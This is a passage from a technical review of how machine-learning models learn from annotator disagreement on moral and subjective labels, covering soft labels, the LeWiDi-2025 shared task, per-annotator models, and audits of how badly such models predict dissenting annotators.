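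The moral dataset partly fits this pattern. Soft labels and repeated labels both beat majority labels on it by every measure, but some other method often did better still. Neither ranked among the best methods in eight combinations across the study, seven of which came from the moral dataset. Its texts had only 3.4 annotators on average, though the experiment doesn't establish that this was the reason.

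On a logical inference dataset with 100 annotators per item, LLaMA 3 learned better from repeating each item with each annotator's label than from soft labels. Training soft-label models for longer did not improve them. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that large models benefit from seeing one label at a time, but repetition made the training data 100 times larger.

Soft labels seem to contain information from annotators that label smoothing lacks. Smoothing moves every hard label slightly towards the middle regardless of what annotators thought, so comparing the two helps test whether soft labels work only because they are less extreme than 0 or 1. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) compared hard labels, smoothing and soft labels on manuscript pages labelled by experts. On transitional pages, which were hard to classify, the divergence from the experts' distribution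 was 0.386 with hard labels, 0.351 with smoothing and 0.275 with soft labels. Only the soft labels' improvement over hard labels was statistically significant.

On the same pages, soft labels lowered accuracy on the most likely label from 44% to 25%. The sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.19), but a team that needs a single answer should check for such a loss. The paper also cautions that divergence is not a neutral measure, because soft-label training optimises a quantity of the same form.

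That caution applies to Muscato and colleagues' results for hate speech, abusive language, irony and stance on controversial topics. With a version of RoBERTa, soft labels reduced JSD from 0.388 to 0.052 for hate speech and from 0.655 to 0.134 for irony, but only from 0.138 to 0.127 for abusive language. They also report better classification. With BERT, another language model, soft labels raised macro F1, which gives each class equal weight, from 47.8 to 71.0 for hate speech. But a model that labelled every post "not hateful" would score 47.8, so the baseline had failed to recognise any hateful posts. For irony, however, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 79% to 74% with soft labels.

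Soft labels probably help most where people really disagree. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the effect of training on vote shares from that of correcting images' labels, and found that soft labels helped more on the more ambiguous of two image datasets. If the same holds for moral questions, soft labels should be most useful for contested acts.

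### The 2025 shared task

A shared task is a competition in which teams build systems for the same data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe the third Learning with Disagreements task, which drew submissions from 15 teams. The organisers supplied four datasets, none of them about moral judgment:

- sarcasm in about 7,000 replies, rated from 1 to 6 by four to six people each
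- irony in 18,778 online exchanges in nine languages, labelled by a pool of 506 people
- similarity of meaning in 500 pairs of questions, rated from −5 to 5 by the same four people
- logical inference in 500 pairs of texts, labelled by another fixed group of four

Earlier editions had scored soft labels with cross-entropy, but a perfect prediction doesn't always score zero on that measure. In the shared example the best possible score is 0.692. The organisers switched to Manhattan distance for irony and inference and to Wasserstein distance for the two rating scales. Wasserstein distance multiplies the share of ratings in the wrong place by how far they would have to move. If everyone rates a reply 6, predicting that everyone will rate it 5 gives a distance of 1, while predicting that everyone will rate it 1 gives a distance of 5.

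The baseline in the table gives every item the most common distribution in the training data. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Distance | Best system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 |
| Irony | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| Similar questions | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Logical inference | Manhattan | 0.233 | 0.595 |

The largest improvements came on the two datasets with only four annotators, who had also written explanations that systems could learn from. On the irony dataset, whose annotators came closest to a large and varied public, the best system's predictions differed from the observed share by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Some of this error was unavoidable, because with five annotators and a true share of 48%, even a correct prediction of 48% would differ from the observed share by about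 19 points on average.

The three highest-ranked systems overall predicted how each annotator would answer and calculated the shares from those predictions, instead of predicting soft labels directly. One of them, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave a language model examples of an annotator's past labels and asked for that person's label on a new item. Leonardelli and colleagues take the ranking as evidence that modelling annotators improves predictions of the whole distribution. But on irony, a system that predicted shares without any information about annotators tied for first place. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions about new people.

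### The same share from different people

Even a perfect soft label does not record who objects. In the example, 30% of group A and 90% of group B call the act wrong. If 48% of each group had done so, the soft label would be the same, and the model would learn the same thing from it. A deployer could not tell whether the two groups disagreed with each other or were each split in the same way.

A team that knew the groups in advance could train on a separate soft label for each, 0.30 and 0.90, but this requires identifying information that an ordinary soft label discards. Training on disagreement also does not reliably make a model fairer to different groups. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, found that it improved fairness under certain configurations.

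*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) discusses another ambiguity in predicted shares. A model might output 0.48 because it has learned that people disagree about such acts, or because it is uncertain about an act unlike any in its training data. Readers can't tell which from the number alone.

### Turning the share back into a verdict

If a deployer keeps only the most likely answer from each soft label, the result is the same as a majority vote. A model that learned every soft label perfectly would then reproduce every majority label. Ordinary accuracy measures agreement with the majority label, so researchers who praise soft labels for improving it are praising them for predicting the majority better.

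Deployers of a model trained on soft labels don't have to use its most likely answer. They could send every item with a predicted share between 40% and 60% to a human reviewer, or have a chatbot explain that people disagree instead of giving a verdict. A model trained on majority labels would be poor at identifying these items, because training pushes its answer on a close vote towards the same extreme as its answer on a unanimous one. Soft labels have a real advantage here, but it depends on how well the model recognises close votes, which average distances over a whole dataset don't measure.

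The deployer also chooses the range that triggers review, and that range can miss a minority that is nearly unanimous. Suppose 5% of group A and 90% of group B call another act wrong. The overall share is about 30%, so under the rule above no human would review the item.

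## Modelling each annotator

A deployer who sees only a predicted share of 30% can't tell that nearly everyone in group B objects to the act. An annotator model keeps that information because it takes both the text and the annotator's identity as input, so it can predict different answers from different annotators about the same text. In the shared example, it can lower its loss by predicting "wrong" for most of group B and "acceptable" for most of group A.

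### One output head per annotator

Most annotator models begin with an encoder, a neural network that turns a text x into a list of numbers, h(x). The encoder is usually a pretrained language model such as BERT, whose list has 768 numbers. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a separate output head, a final layer that turns those numbers into label probabilities. For annotator j, the prediction is

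pⱼ(y | x) = softmax(Wⱼ h(x) + bⱼ)

where the weights Wⱼ and constants bⱼ belong to annotator j alone. The loss adds up the cross-entropy of every label that exists:

L = −Σ log pⱼ(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ)

Here yᵢⱼ is annotator j's label for item i, and the sum leaves out every item that j did not label. Training updates the shared encoder using all the labels, but updates j's head using only j's own. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tried training a complete model for each annotator, with nothing shared between the models, but this can take prohibitively long.

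They tested the designs on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, and on Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled for six emotions. At test time they took a majority vote over all the heads. This vote matched or beat a model trained on majority labels in all seven tasks, and disagreement among the heads predicted disagreement among the annotators better than standard measures of model uncertainty did. The tests showed that a team can model annotators separately without losing accuracy on the majority label, but they did not measure how well each head predicted its own annotator's labels.

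Training on individual labels may help a model predict even the majority label, because majority labels can contradict each other. Suppose two posts contain the same insult, but a different panel of annotators judges each one. If one panel finds the insult hateful and the other doesn't, the merged dataset gives opposite labels to nearly identical posts. Each annotator may still have been consistent, and a model with a separate head for each annotator can learn from that consistency.

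The weakness of this design is that it needs many labels from each annotator. With BERT and two possible answers, each head has 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 parameters to learn. The average annotator of the hate speech posts had labelled about 4,800 of them, but a crowdworker may label only a few dozen items.

### A learned vector per annotator

Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, kept a single output head for everyone and represented each annotator by a vector, a list of 768 numbers that the model learns during training. It adds the annotator's vector uⱼ to the text's numbers before the shared head makes a prediction:

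pⱼ(y | x) = softmax(W(h(x) + uⱼ) + b)

Their loss has three parts:

L = cross-entropy + λ Σ ‖uⱼ‖ + α Σ C(j, k)

The second part penalises long vectors, so an annotator's vector stays near zero unless the labels support moving it. The third part compares pairs of annotators who labelled the same item, pulling their vectors together if they gave the same label and pushing them apart if they did not. The constants λ and α set the strength of these two parts.

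Mokhberian and colleagues compared the vectors with separate heads and with a model trained on majority labels. For each annotator, they calculated an F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses. They then averaged the scores, so an annotator with ten labels counted as much as one with a thousand.

| Task | Annotators | Labels per annotator (mean) | Majority-label model | Separate heads | Vectors |
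|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 819 | 60 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Toxicity | 334 | 35 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Irony | 74 | 192 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |

Giving each annotator a separate head worked less well than ignoring individual differences. But when the researchers pooled all the labels into one score, which gives prolific annotators more weight, the heads beat the majority-label model on all three tasks. The heads had evidently learned the prolific annotators well and the others badly. The vectors' advantage on irony is small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

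A vector added in this way can represent less than its 768 numbers suggest. If the shared head is a single linear layer, multiplying out the formula gives

W(h(x) + uⱼ) + b = W h(x) + b + W uⱼ

The last term doesn't depend on the text, so each annotator shifts the scores by a constant amount. With two possible answers, the vector reduces to one number, the annotator's general readiness to say "wrong". A few dozen labels are enough for a rough estimate of one number, which may be why the design works with sparse data. But with only that number to distinguish annotators, the model can't represent two who rank acts in opposite orders.

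Other ways of combining text and annotator avoid this limit. Xu and Jurgens write the general form as softmax(φ(h(x), uⱼ)), where φ is any function the model can learn. If φ includes a nonlinear layer, an annotator's effect can vary with the text. Xu and Jurgens say vector-based models can handle thousands of annotators who each supply few labels.

A team can also cluster annotators who tend to agree and model each cluster instead of each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does this and reports better results than both majority voting and individual models, with less training compute. However, a dissenter whose views match no cluster gets the predictions of the closest one.

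### Past labels in the prompt

A large language model needs no head or vector for each person. It can read a sample of someone's past labels and continue the pattern, an ability called in-context learning. If d describes the task and the annotator, the prediction is

p(y | d, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), x)

where the pairs are texts that the annotator has already labelled, and x is the new one.

Sorensen and Choi won the 2025 shared task with this design (*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025). They trained a 12-billion-parameter language model first on more than 40 datasets containing human variation or uncertainty, then on the competition data, in sequences that each contained only one person's ratings. This trained the model to infer how someone labels from a few examples. To make a prediction, they filled the prompt with randomly chosen past labels, about 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm, and took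 the model's probability for each permitted answer.

Giving the model one example of an annotator's past labels instead of many raised the average error on sarcasm ratings from 15.6% to 18.5% of the scale's width, and the error rate on irony labels from 28.9% to 30.5%. Removing the annotators' demographic details made little difference. With prompting alone, and neither stage of extra training, the same model got 33.6% of irony labels wrong, more than the 31.6% error rate of always guessing the most common label.

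Compared with that last figure, using about 16 of a person's earlier answers, together with all the extra training, prevented fewer than three mistakes per hundred irony labels. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, no other team predicted individual irony labels significantly better than guessing the most common label would. The choice of examples may help a little. Ignatev and colleagues, who came second, used ten examples per annotator and got more consistent results when they balanced the labels among them than when they picked examples at random or by similarity to the new text.

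On the two datasets with only four annotators, a much smaller model based on BERT performed best. It was trained on pairs of text and annotator, and got 12.4% of inference labels wrong, compared with 27.0% for Sorensen and Choi's method. Each of the four annotators supplied more than 340 training labels, far more than fit in a prompt. Each dataset had only 50 test items, so this is modest evidence that a model trained directly on each person's labels does better when those labels are plentiful.

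| Design | Learned numbers per annotator (BERT, two answers) | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 1,538 | Few annotators with many labels each |
| Vector with a shared head | 768 | Many annotators with few labels each |
| Past labels in the prompt | None | Many annotators with a few dozen labels each |

### Twenty-three annotators and five moral foundations

Ren and colleagues tested annotator models on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, whose 23 annotators marked which moral concerns a tweet expressed. They trained a separate classifier for each of the five foundations. The care classifier, for example, predicts whether a given annotator would mark the virtue (care), the vice (harm) or neither.

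Their smaller model gives each annotator a bias for each of the three classes. The encoder and a shared layer produce three base scores for the tweet, the model adds the annotator's three biases, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities:

pⱼ(y | x) = softmax(W h(x) + b + Bⱼ)

With 23 annotators and three classes, the biases add only 23 × 3 = 69 parameters to each classifier. A penalty keeps the average bias near zero, so the base scores describe a typical annotator and Bⱼ describes how far annotator j departs from the typical one.

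The model adds each annotator's learned bias to the log-odds of an answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability to that of its alternative. In the shared example the base probability of "wrong" is 0.48, so the log-odds are log(0.48/0.52), or −0.08. If an annotator's bias is 2, the total is 1.92, and the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^−1.92), or about 0.87. The same bias would raise a base probability of 0.30 to 0.76 and one of 0.05 to 0.28. The model therefore predicts that this annotator will call most contested acts wrong but still accept most acts that nearly everyone accepts. It also predicts that she ranks acts in the same order as everyone else.

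The larger model lifts that restriction. A shared layer first compresses BERT's 768 numbers to 256, which we can call z(x), and each annotator has a separate linear layer on top:

pⱼ(y | x) = softmax(Wⱼ z(x) + bⱼ)

Each layer has 3 × 256 weights and 3 constants, making 771 parameters per annotator and 17,733 in all. This is again the separate-heads design, which suits the corpus because the average annotator labelled several thousand tweets.

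Ren and colleagues compared both models with a version of BERT that ignored which annotator gave each label. They scored predictions of individual labels by macro F1, because between 80% and 91% of the labels for each foundation were "neither", so a model could be highly accurate by always predicting "neither".

| Model | Authority | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Purity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
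| No annotator information | 57.3 | 67.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 62.6 |
| Bias per annotator | 64.6 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 66.8 |
| Linear layer per annotator | 71.3 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 72.8 |

All of these tests used new tweets but known annotators. Ren and colleagues kept every label for a tweet on the same side of the split between training and test data, so no model was tested on a tweet it had trained on. But all the models had trained on labels from the same 23 people, so the scores don't measure how well they would predict anyone else's labels.

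The version without annotator information is also easy to outperform, since it predicts only one label per tweet. The gain from the smaller annotator model to the larger one is more informative because both use annotator information. It suggests that annotators differ in how they respond to particular kinds of tweet, not only in how often they use each label. Differences in moral outlook could produce that pattern, but so could the uneven division of work. Groups of annotators had labelled different topics, and a separate layer can adapt to a topic as well as to a person.

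Ren and colleagues report larger gains for authority, loyalty and purity. Annotators agreed least on these foundations, and according to the theory behind the corpus, fewer people endorse them. The pattern is clear for authority and purity, but the gain for loyalty (7.9 points) was barely larger than the gain for care (7.7 points).

They then averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators to get one label per tweet. The smaller model predicted the merged label about as well as a model trained on merged labels, but the larger one was substantially worse. Ren and colleagues attribute the larger model's result to including predictions for annotators on topics they had never labelled. Jury learning could have the same problem, because the software produces a vote for any juror on any item, including items unlike anything that person has judged.

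### Annotators with few or no labels

The penalties that keep a model from overfitting to a few labels also pull its predictions for annotators with few labels towards the average. Suppose the base probability of "wrong" is 0.48 for every act, and the loss includes half the square of an annotator's bias. If an annotator's only label is "wrong", the bias that minimises the loss gives a predicted probability of 0.58 that their next label will be "wrong" too. With five labels, all "wrong", the prediction is 0.76, and with twenty it is 0.89. For an annotator with no labels, the bias is zero and the model predicts 0.48, the same as for the crowd.

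A model of this kind treats a dissenter with few labels partly as a typical annotator. This is statistically sensible, but if most members of group B had labelled only a handful of items, the model would understate their disagreement with group A even though the dataset had kept every label.

A team can respond by choosing more carefully which labels to collect. *ACTOR* (2023) uses a model with separate heads to select both the next item and the annotator who should label it. With about 30% of the labelling budget, it performed comparably to full training. This saves money on annotators already in the pool, but the team still has to learn about any new annotator from scratch.

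*Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation* (Golazizian and colleagues, 2024) addressed that problem using the Moral Foundations Subjective Corpus. According to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025), the model first learns the general pattern of the task from existing annotators, then uses a small, deliberately selected set of labels from each new annotator to learn how that person departs from the pattern. The selection matters because a new annotator's label for a contested act may reveal a lot about how they differ from the rest, while their label for an act that everyone condemns reveals almost nothing.

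Henderson and colleagues asked whether a model could learn about annotators from their other writing. They used a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The data included 212,000 verdicts by about 13,000 commenters, who had also written 3.6 million other comments in the forum. The verdicts are judgments of conduct, so this task is closer to the shared example than marking moral themes in tweets is.

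For each new dispute, the researchers gave the model some of the commenter's other comments and asked it to predict the verdict.

| Information about the commenter | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| All other comments | 65.9% | 55.9 |
| Five random comments | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Five comments most similar to the dispute | 71.4% | 62.6 |

Five relevant comments helped, but adding every comment removed the benefit, presumably because most of the text was unrelated to the dispute. Comments that disclosed a particular kind of personal information, such as attitudes, relationships or past experiences, were less useful. Demographic disclosures were the most useful kind, but reached only 58.6. About 75% of the most similar comments fitted none of the researchers' categories. Since commenters in this forum mostly judge other people's disputes, many of the useful comments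 were probably verdicts on similar cases. If so, the experiment is better evidence for the value of past judgments than for the value of personal disclosures.

A model that always answered that the poster had done nothing wrong would be nearly as accurate as the best model, because about 70% of all verdicts were the same, though its macro F1 would be only about 41. The testing also used new disputes, not new people. Henderson and colleagues warn that someone responsible for consulting a population might use such a model instead, and they discourage that use.

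### What a learned bias means

Suppose the model gives an annotator a bias of +2 towards "wrong". She might have a strict morality, take "wrong" to include anything against the rules, or press the first button, marked "wrong", whenever she is unsure. As with the statistical model of Chew and colleagues, we can't tell which from the number. If she became a juror, the model would cast the same votes for her in each case, but they would express a moral view only if the bias came from her strict morality.

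The evidence from Ren and colleagues rules out some simple explanations based on habit. Two annotators had similar biases for care, both marking harm more readily than the typical annotator, but opposite biases for fairness. An annotator who simply tended to tick boxes would have shown the same bias on both foundations. Two others leaned towards "neither" on both, which could reflect caution, a narrow reading of the definitions or a wish to finish quickly. Even the opposite biases for fairness might come from different interpretations of fairness in the guidelines.

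Most of the predictive value of these biases seems to come from how often each person uses each label. Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with a simple ratio, the annotator's rate of using a label divided by the overall rate, and the predictions were about as good. They still think the learned biases contain additional structure, because the biases and the ratios differ considerably in size. But the learned biases don't predict clearly better, so there is little reason to call that structure moral.

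Mokhberian and colleagues found that their vectors reflected how often an annotator sided with the majority. They added invented annotators to each dataset, eight who always gave the majority label and eight who never did, and the model placed the two groups far apart. Real annotators were spread out similarly between them. An annotator who had read the scale backwards would end up near the invented dissenters, and so might one with unusual but carefully considered convictions. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate careless labels from real disagreement.

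The separate layers in Ren and colleagues' larger model can capture more than a general tendency, but they too learn only from labels. Sarumi, Welch and Braun point out in *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) that two annotators can choose the same label for different reasons. One may condemn an act because it hurts someone, and the other because it betrays a friend. Their labels will match until they judge an act that causes harm but involves no betrayal. If the training data contain few such cases, the model can't predict that the annotators will disagree.

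Sarumi and colleagues used a dataset in which four annotators had explained their logical inference labels, and trained models to generate explanations in each annotator's style. They report that macro F1 on the labels rose from 70.5 in their earlier work to 93.9. The increase is hard to attribute to the explanations, because in their better design they froze the label classifier while training the explanation generator. The generated explanations were only moderately similar in meaning to the real ones, with a typical score of about 0.5 out of 1.

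To learn what a bias means, a team needs evidence other than more labels of the same kind. It could reword the instructions for a random half of the annotators and see whether the biases change. It could ask a question with no moral content in the same format, such as whether a text mentions a child, because a preference for the first button would show up there too. It could also compare the biases with annotators' answers to a moral values questionnaire. The Twitter corpus annotators did complete such a questionnaire, but Ren and colleagues could not obtain their answers.

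## Checking whose judgments the models predict badly

A team can measure how well the model predicts an annotator's labels even if it can't say why those labels lean one way. It should do so before counting any predicted votes, because a model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about particular people.

### What to measure

The audit uses labels that the team kept out of training, each still linked to the person who gave it. The team calculates the model's error for every annotator and then for every group the team wants to represent. It compares these errors with those of a model that makes the same prediction for every annotator, which shows how much using the annotator's identity reduces error. It also compares them with how often annotators change their own answers when asked the same question again, since a model can't be expected to predict people's answers much more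 reliably than they repeat them.

Suppose the 100 annotators in the shared example have each judged many other acts, with these invented results:

| | Annotators | Annotator model's error | Error when ignoring identity | Own answers changed on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 12% | 20% | 10% |
| Group B | 30 | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| All | 100 | 20% | 26% | 10% |

Modelling annotators cut the error in the bottom row from 26% to 20%, but all of the improvement came from group A. For group B, the model does no better than one that has no information about who is judging, even though group B's members are as consistent as group A's. A group's average can also hide differences between its members. Group B's 40% might come from 20 people with an error of 30% and ten with an error of 60%, which is worse than a coin toss.

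The team should give each annotator equal weight when it averages the results, as Mokhberian and colleagues did, and should expect some bad results by chance. If the model's true error rate were 20% for every annotator and the team tested it on 20 labels from each, it would still get at least 35% of those labels wrong for about nine of the 100 annotators. A poor score for one person is a reason to collect more labels from them before drawing conclusions.

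Comparing groups is harder when their members have judged different items, since one group may have received more difficult ones. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) had this problem with toxicity ratings in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They warn that their scores can be used to compare models within a group, but not to compare groups. A team planning an audit can avoid the problem by giving all annotators the same test items.

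The repeat rate matters because a person's earlier answer can be used to predict their next one. A model error of 26% is poor if people almost never change their answers, but it is about as good as predicting from their earlier answers if they contradict themselves a quarter of the time, as annotators did on contested items in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues. A perfect model could do somewhat better than the earlier answers, because its predictions would not include their accidental errors. If people with settled views accidentally change 10% of their answers when asked again, the lowest achievable error is about 5%.

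The team can't tell from these figures how large a gap is acceptable. Xu and Jurgens observe that most fairness evaluations in this field are descriptive, meaning they report differences without judging them against a standard. The team has to set its own standard, preferably before it sees the results.

### Annotators who disagree with the rest

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whose judgments these models predict badly. The researchers collected 46 English datasets in which people had rated texts on a numerical scale or answered yes or no, and tested 15 algorithms on each. The algorithms included models with a separate head for each annotator, methods from recommender systems and a general model for predicting missing entries in tables. Three very simple methods predicted an average, such as the mean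 of everyone else's ratings of the same text.

For each annotator, the researchers calculated a disagreement score from the training data:

D = the average, over the texts the annotator rated, of (other raters who gave a different rating) / (all other raters of that text)

In the shared example, an annotator who called the act wrong would score 52/99, or 0.53, and one who called it acceptable would score 48/99, or 0.48. The gap between the two scores is larger when few annotators take one of the sides. The formula counts every difference equally, so on a scale from 0 to 100, ratings of 60 and 61 count as much disagreement as ratings of 60 and 5.

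They then fitted a regression, which estimates how error changes with each of several factors while holding the others fixed:

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃C + ε

Y is an algorithm's mean squared error for one annotator, divided by the square of the rating scale's range so that errors on different scales are comparable. S is sparsity, the share of the dataset's texts that the annotator did not rate, and C is the logarithm of one plus the number of test labels from that annotator. The regression measures D, S and C in standard deviations from the dataset's average. The constant α has a separate value for each combination of algorithm and dataset, so the regression only compares annotators within the same combination. ε is the variation in Y that the other terms don't explain.

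Each standard deviation of disagreement raised the normalised error by 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.033. For a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a yes or no, this means 2.5 more mistakes per hundred labels. The model would make about ten more mistakes per hundred when predicting someone two standard deviations above the average than someone two below it. The estimate for sparsity was 0.001, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003, so the study found no significant effect of having fewer labels.

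Part of the disagreement effect is built into the simplest methods, because a method that predicts the average of everyone else's ratings must do worse for people who differ from everyone else. But the effect barely changed when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out each family of algorithms in turn, including the averages, and it remained when they repeatedly resampled the 16 families of datasets. The more elaborate models evidently share some of the weakness of a simple average. On some datasets they were also less accurate than a simple average, which is a good reason for every audit to include a model that ignores identity.

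The sparsity result may still be compatible with the earlier argument that models pull predictions for people with few labels towards the average. That pull adds little error for people whose views are already close to the average, so having few labels should mainly worsen predictions for dissenters. The regression couldn't detect this because it had no term for the combination of high disagreement and few labels. The researchers also didn't test what happens when some of a person's labels are removed. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, so some unmeasured factor might affect both how much people label and how they judge.

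The test was also easier than the task a jury would face, because every text in the test data had at least one training label from someone else, so an algorithm could draw on other people's reactions to it. The study can't show how well these algorithms would predict dissenters' judgments of a text that nobody has rated. Only two of the datasets concerned moral rules, and their raters said how widely people believe a rule, not whether they accepted it themselves.

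Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want high performance should focus on guidelines that increase agreement. That makes sense when annotators disagree because they are confused, but the model was supposed to learn their moral disagreements.

### What demographic information adds

A team with few labels from an annotator may want to predict that person's answers from their age, religion or gender. This risks the ecological fallacy, which is inferring a person's view from a group average. In the shared example, predicting each annotator's answer from the majority of their group would be wrong about 21 people in group A and three in group B. Predicting "acceptable" for everyone would be wrong about 48. Using group membership therefore halves the errors in this tidy example, but the remaining 24 all concern people who disagree with their own group.

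Predicting a group's judgments does not involve the fallacy. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* trains a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults to predict which groups will view an image more favourably. Treating its prediction for Republican men as one Republican man's vote would be the fallacy.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographic information improves predictions of individual annotators' labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, drawn from the dataset that Gordon and colleagues used for jury learning. Their baseline model had a separate head for each annotator. A second version added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group, using one characteristic at a time: gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third version had the same layers but assigned people to groups at random, because extra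 layers could improve a model even if the groups were unrelated to how people label.

The table gives some of the macro F1 scores, where higher is better.

| Annotators | Separate heads only | Real groups added | Random groups added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

None of the differences between models was statistically significant, and the random groups did about as well as the real ones. The average annotator had supplied only 22 labels, so group information should have had room to help. But the experiment didn't test combinations such as gender and education together, and the researchers expect group information to help more when the comments are about the groups themselves.

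*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) did test combinations. Its five datasets covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, and contained 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. The researchers trained Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, to predict each person's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

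When the model predicted known annotators' ratings of new texts, the four characteristics helped a little and the identification number helped much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. When the model predicted the ratings of people whose labels it had never seen, neither the number nor the characteristics meaningfully improved on using the text alone. A new annotator's number couldn't help, but the characteristics should have helped if the model had learned how they relate to people's judgments.

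The researchers then separated annotators with a unique combination of characteristics from those with a common one. Predictions improved mainly for the annotators with unique combinations, and not consistently for the others. The model had apparently used the four characteristics to identify individuals whose labels it had been trained on. An audit that tests only known annotators would therefore overstate how much demographic information helps. If a jury will include people who have supplied no labels, the team needs to keep some annotators out of training and test the model on them.

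The evidence on whether demographics improve predictions is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) in which adding annotators' demographic characteristics to the text improved predictions, while adding their identification numbers made predictions worse. They suggest that the data or the model's design may explain the difference. All five of their own datasets had only American annotators, and none contained moral verdicts. Henderson and colleagues found that demographic disclosures slightly improved predictions of forum verdicts.

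Other characteristics may be more useful for moral questions. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people's moral values influenced their judgments of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did. This is another reason to ask annotators about their values. However, a score for "cares about loyalty" is also only a summary of a person, and a team would have to test whether it improves predictions for people who are not in the training data.

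### A seat with the wrong vote

The model therefore tends to predict the judgments of people with unusual moral views less accurately from their labels, and their group's average may also describe them badly. A deployer could put such a person on a jury and still count a predicted vote that the person would not have cast.

Suppose a jury judging the act in the shared example has six seats for group A and six for group B. If the jurors voted in person, an average of 6 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.9 = 7.2 would say "wrong". Now suppose the model's predictions for group B are too close to the majority view, so that it predicts only half the group would say "wrong" and is mistaken about 40% of its members, as in the audit table. The expected number of votes for "wrong" falls to 6 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.5 = 4.8, and the verdict will usually be "acceptable". Checking only the jury's composition would not reveal this error,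 because group B still holds half the seats.

The damage is this large because the mistakes are all in the same direction. An audit should therefore record which answer the model wrongly predicted, as well as how often it was wrong. A model whose predictions are too lenient for 20% of group B and too strict for another 20% has the same error rate as one whose predictions are too lenient for 40%, but it distorts the balance of votes much less.

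### Unusual convictions or careless labels

Careless annotators could explain the link between disagreement and error. Someone who clicks at random often disagrees with other people, and no model can predict random clicks. If carelessness explained most of the high disagreement scores, the models would mostly be failing to predict noise, which is less troubling than failing to predict people's moral views. Lowmanstone and colleagues can't rule this out, because they relied on the original datasets' creators to ensure that labels reflected people's real judgments.

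Research on careless annotators gives some reason to doubt that explanation. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets that still contained the labels of people who had failed quality checks. In one, 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and 19 of them had failed. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of whom had failed. Most of those who failed gave answers similar to everyone else's, and the ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time.

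An annotator model easily learns to predict a careless annotator who always gives the same answer. If that is also the most common answer, the annotator will agree with others fairly often. Such annotators would have low disagreement and low error, so they can't explain why people with high disagreement are hard to predict. But the evidence comes from only 59 people, and some who looked ordinary may have clicked at random part of the time.

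Fleisig and colleagues tested three common filters for removing annotators who disagree too much, and all three often removed genuine dissenters. Once a filter had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels generally moved further from the labels of annotators who had passed the quality checks.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model for separating careless labels from disagreement between groups. The model assumes that each group has its own correct answer to each item and estimates how often each annotator gives their group's answer. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumed one correct answer for everyone.

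This would keep group B from being judged unreliable because it disagrees with group A, but it would not protect people who disagree with their own group. If the model took each group's majority answer as correct, it would treat the three members of group B who find the act acceptable and the 21 members of group A who find it wrong as mistaken. The simulated annotators also followed the model's own assumption that members of a group agree unless they are careless, so the 0.81 doesn't show how well the method would work when careful members of a group disagree.

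The most direct test is to ask the same people to judge the same items again a few weeks later, with the order of the answers reversed for half of the items. The table shows possible results for three invented annotators answering two-option questions.

| Annotator | Disagrees with others | Model's error | Answers changed, same order | Answers changed, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
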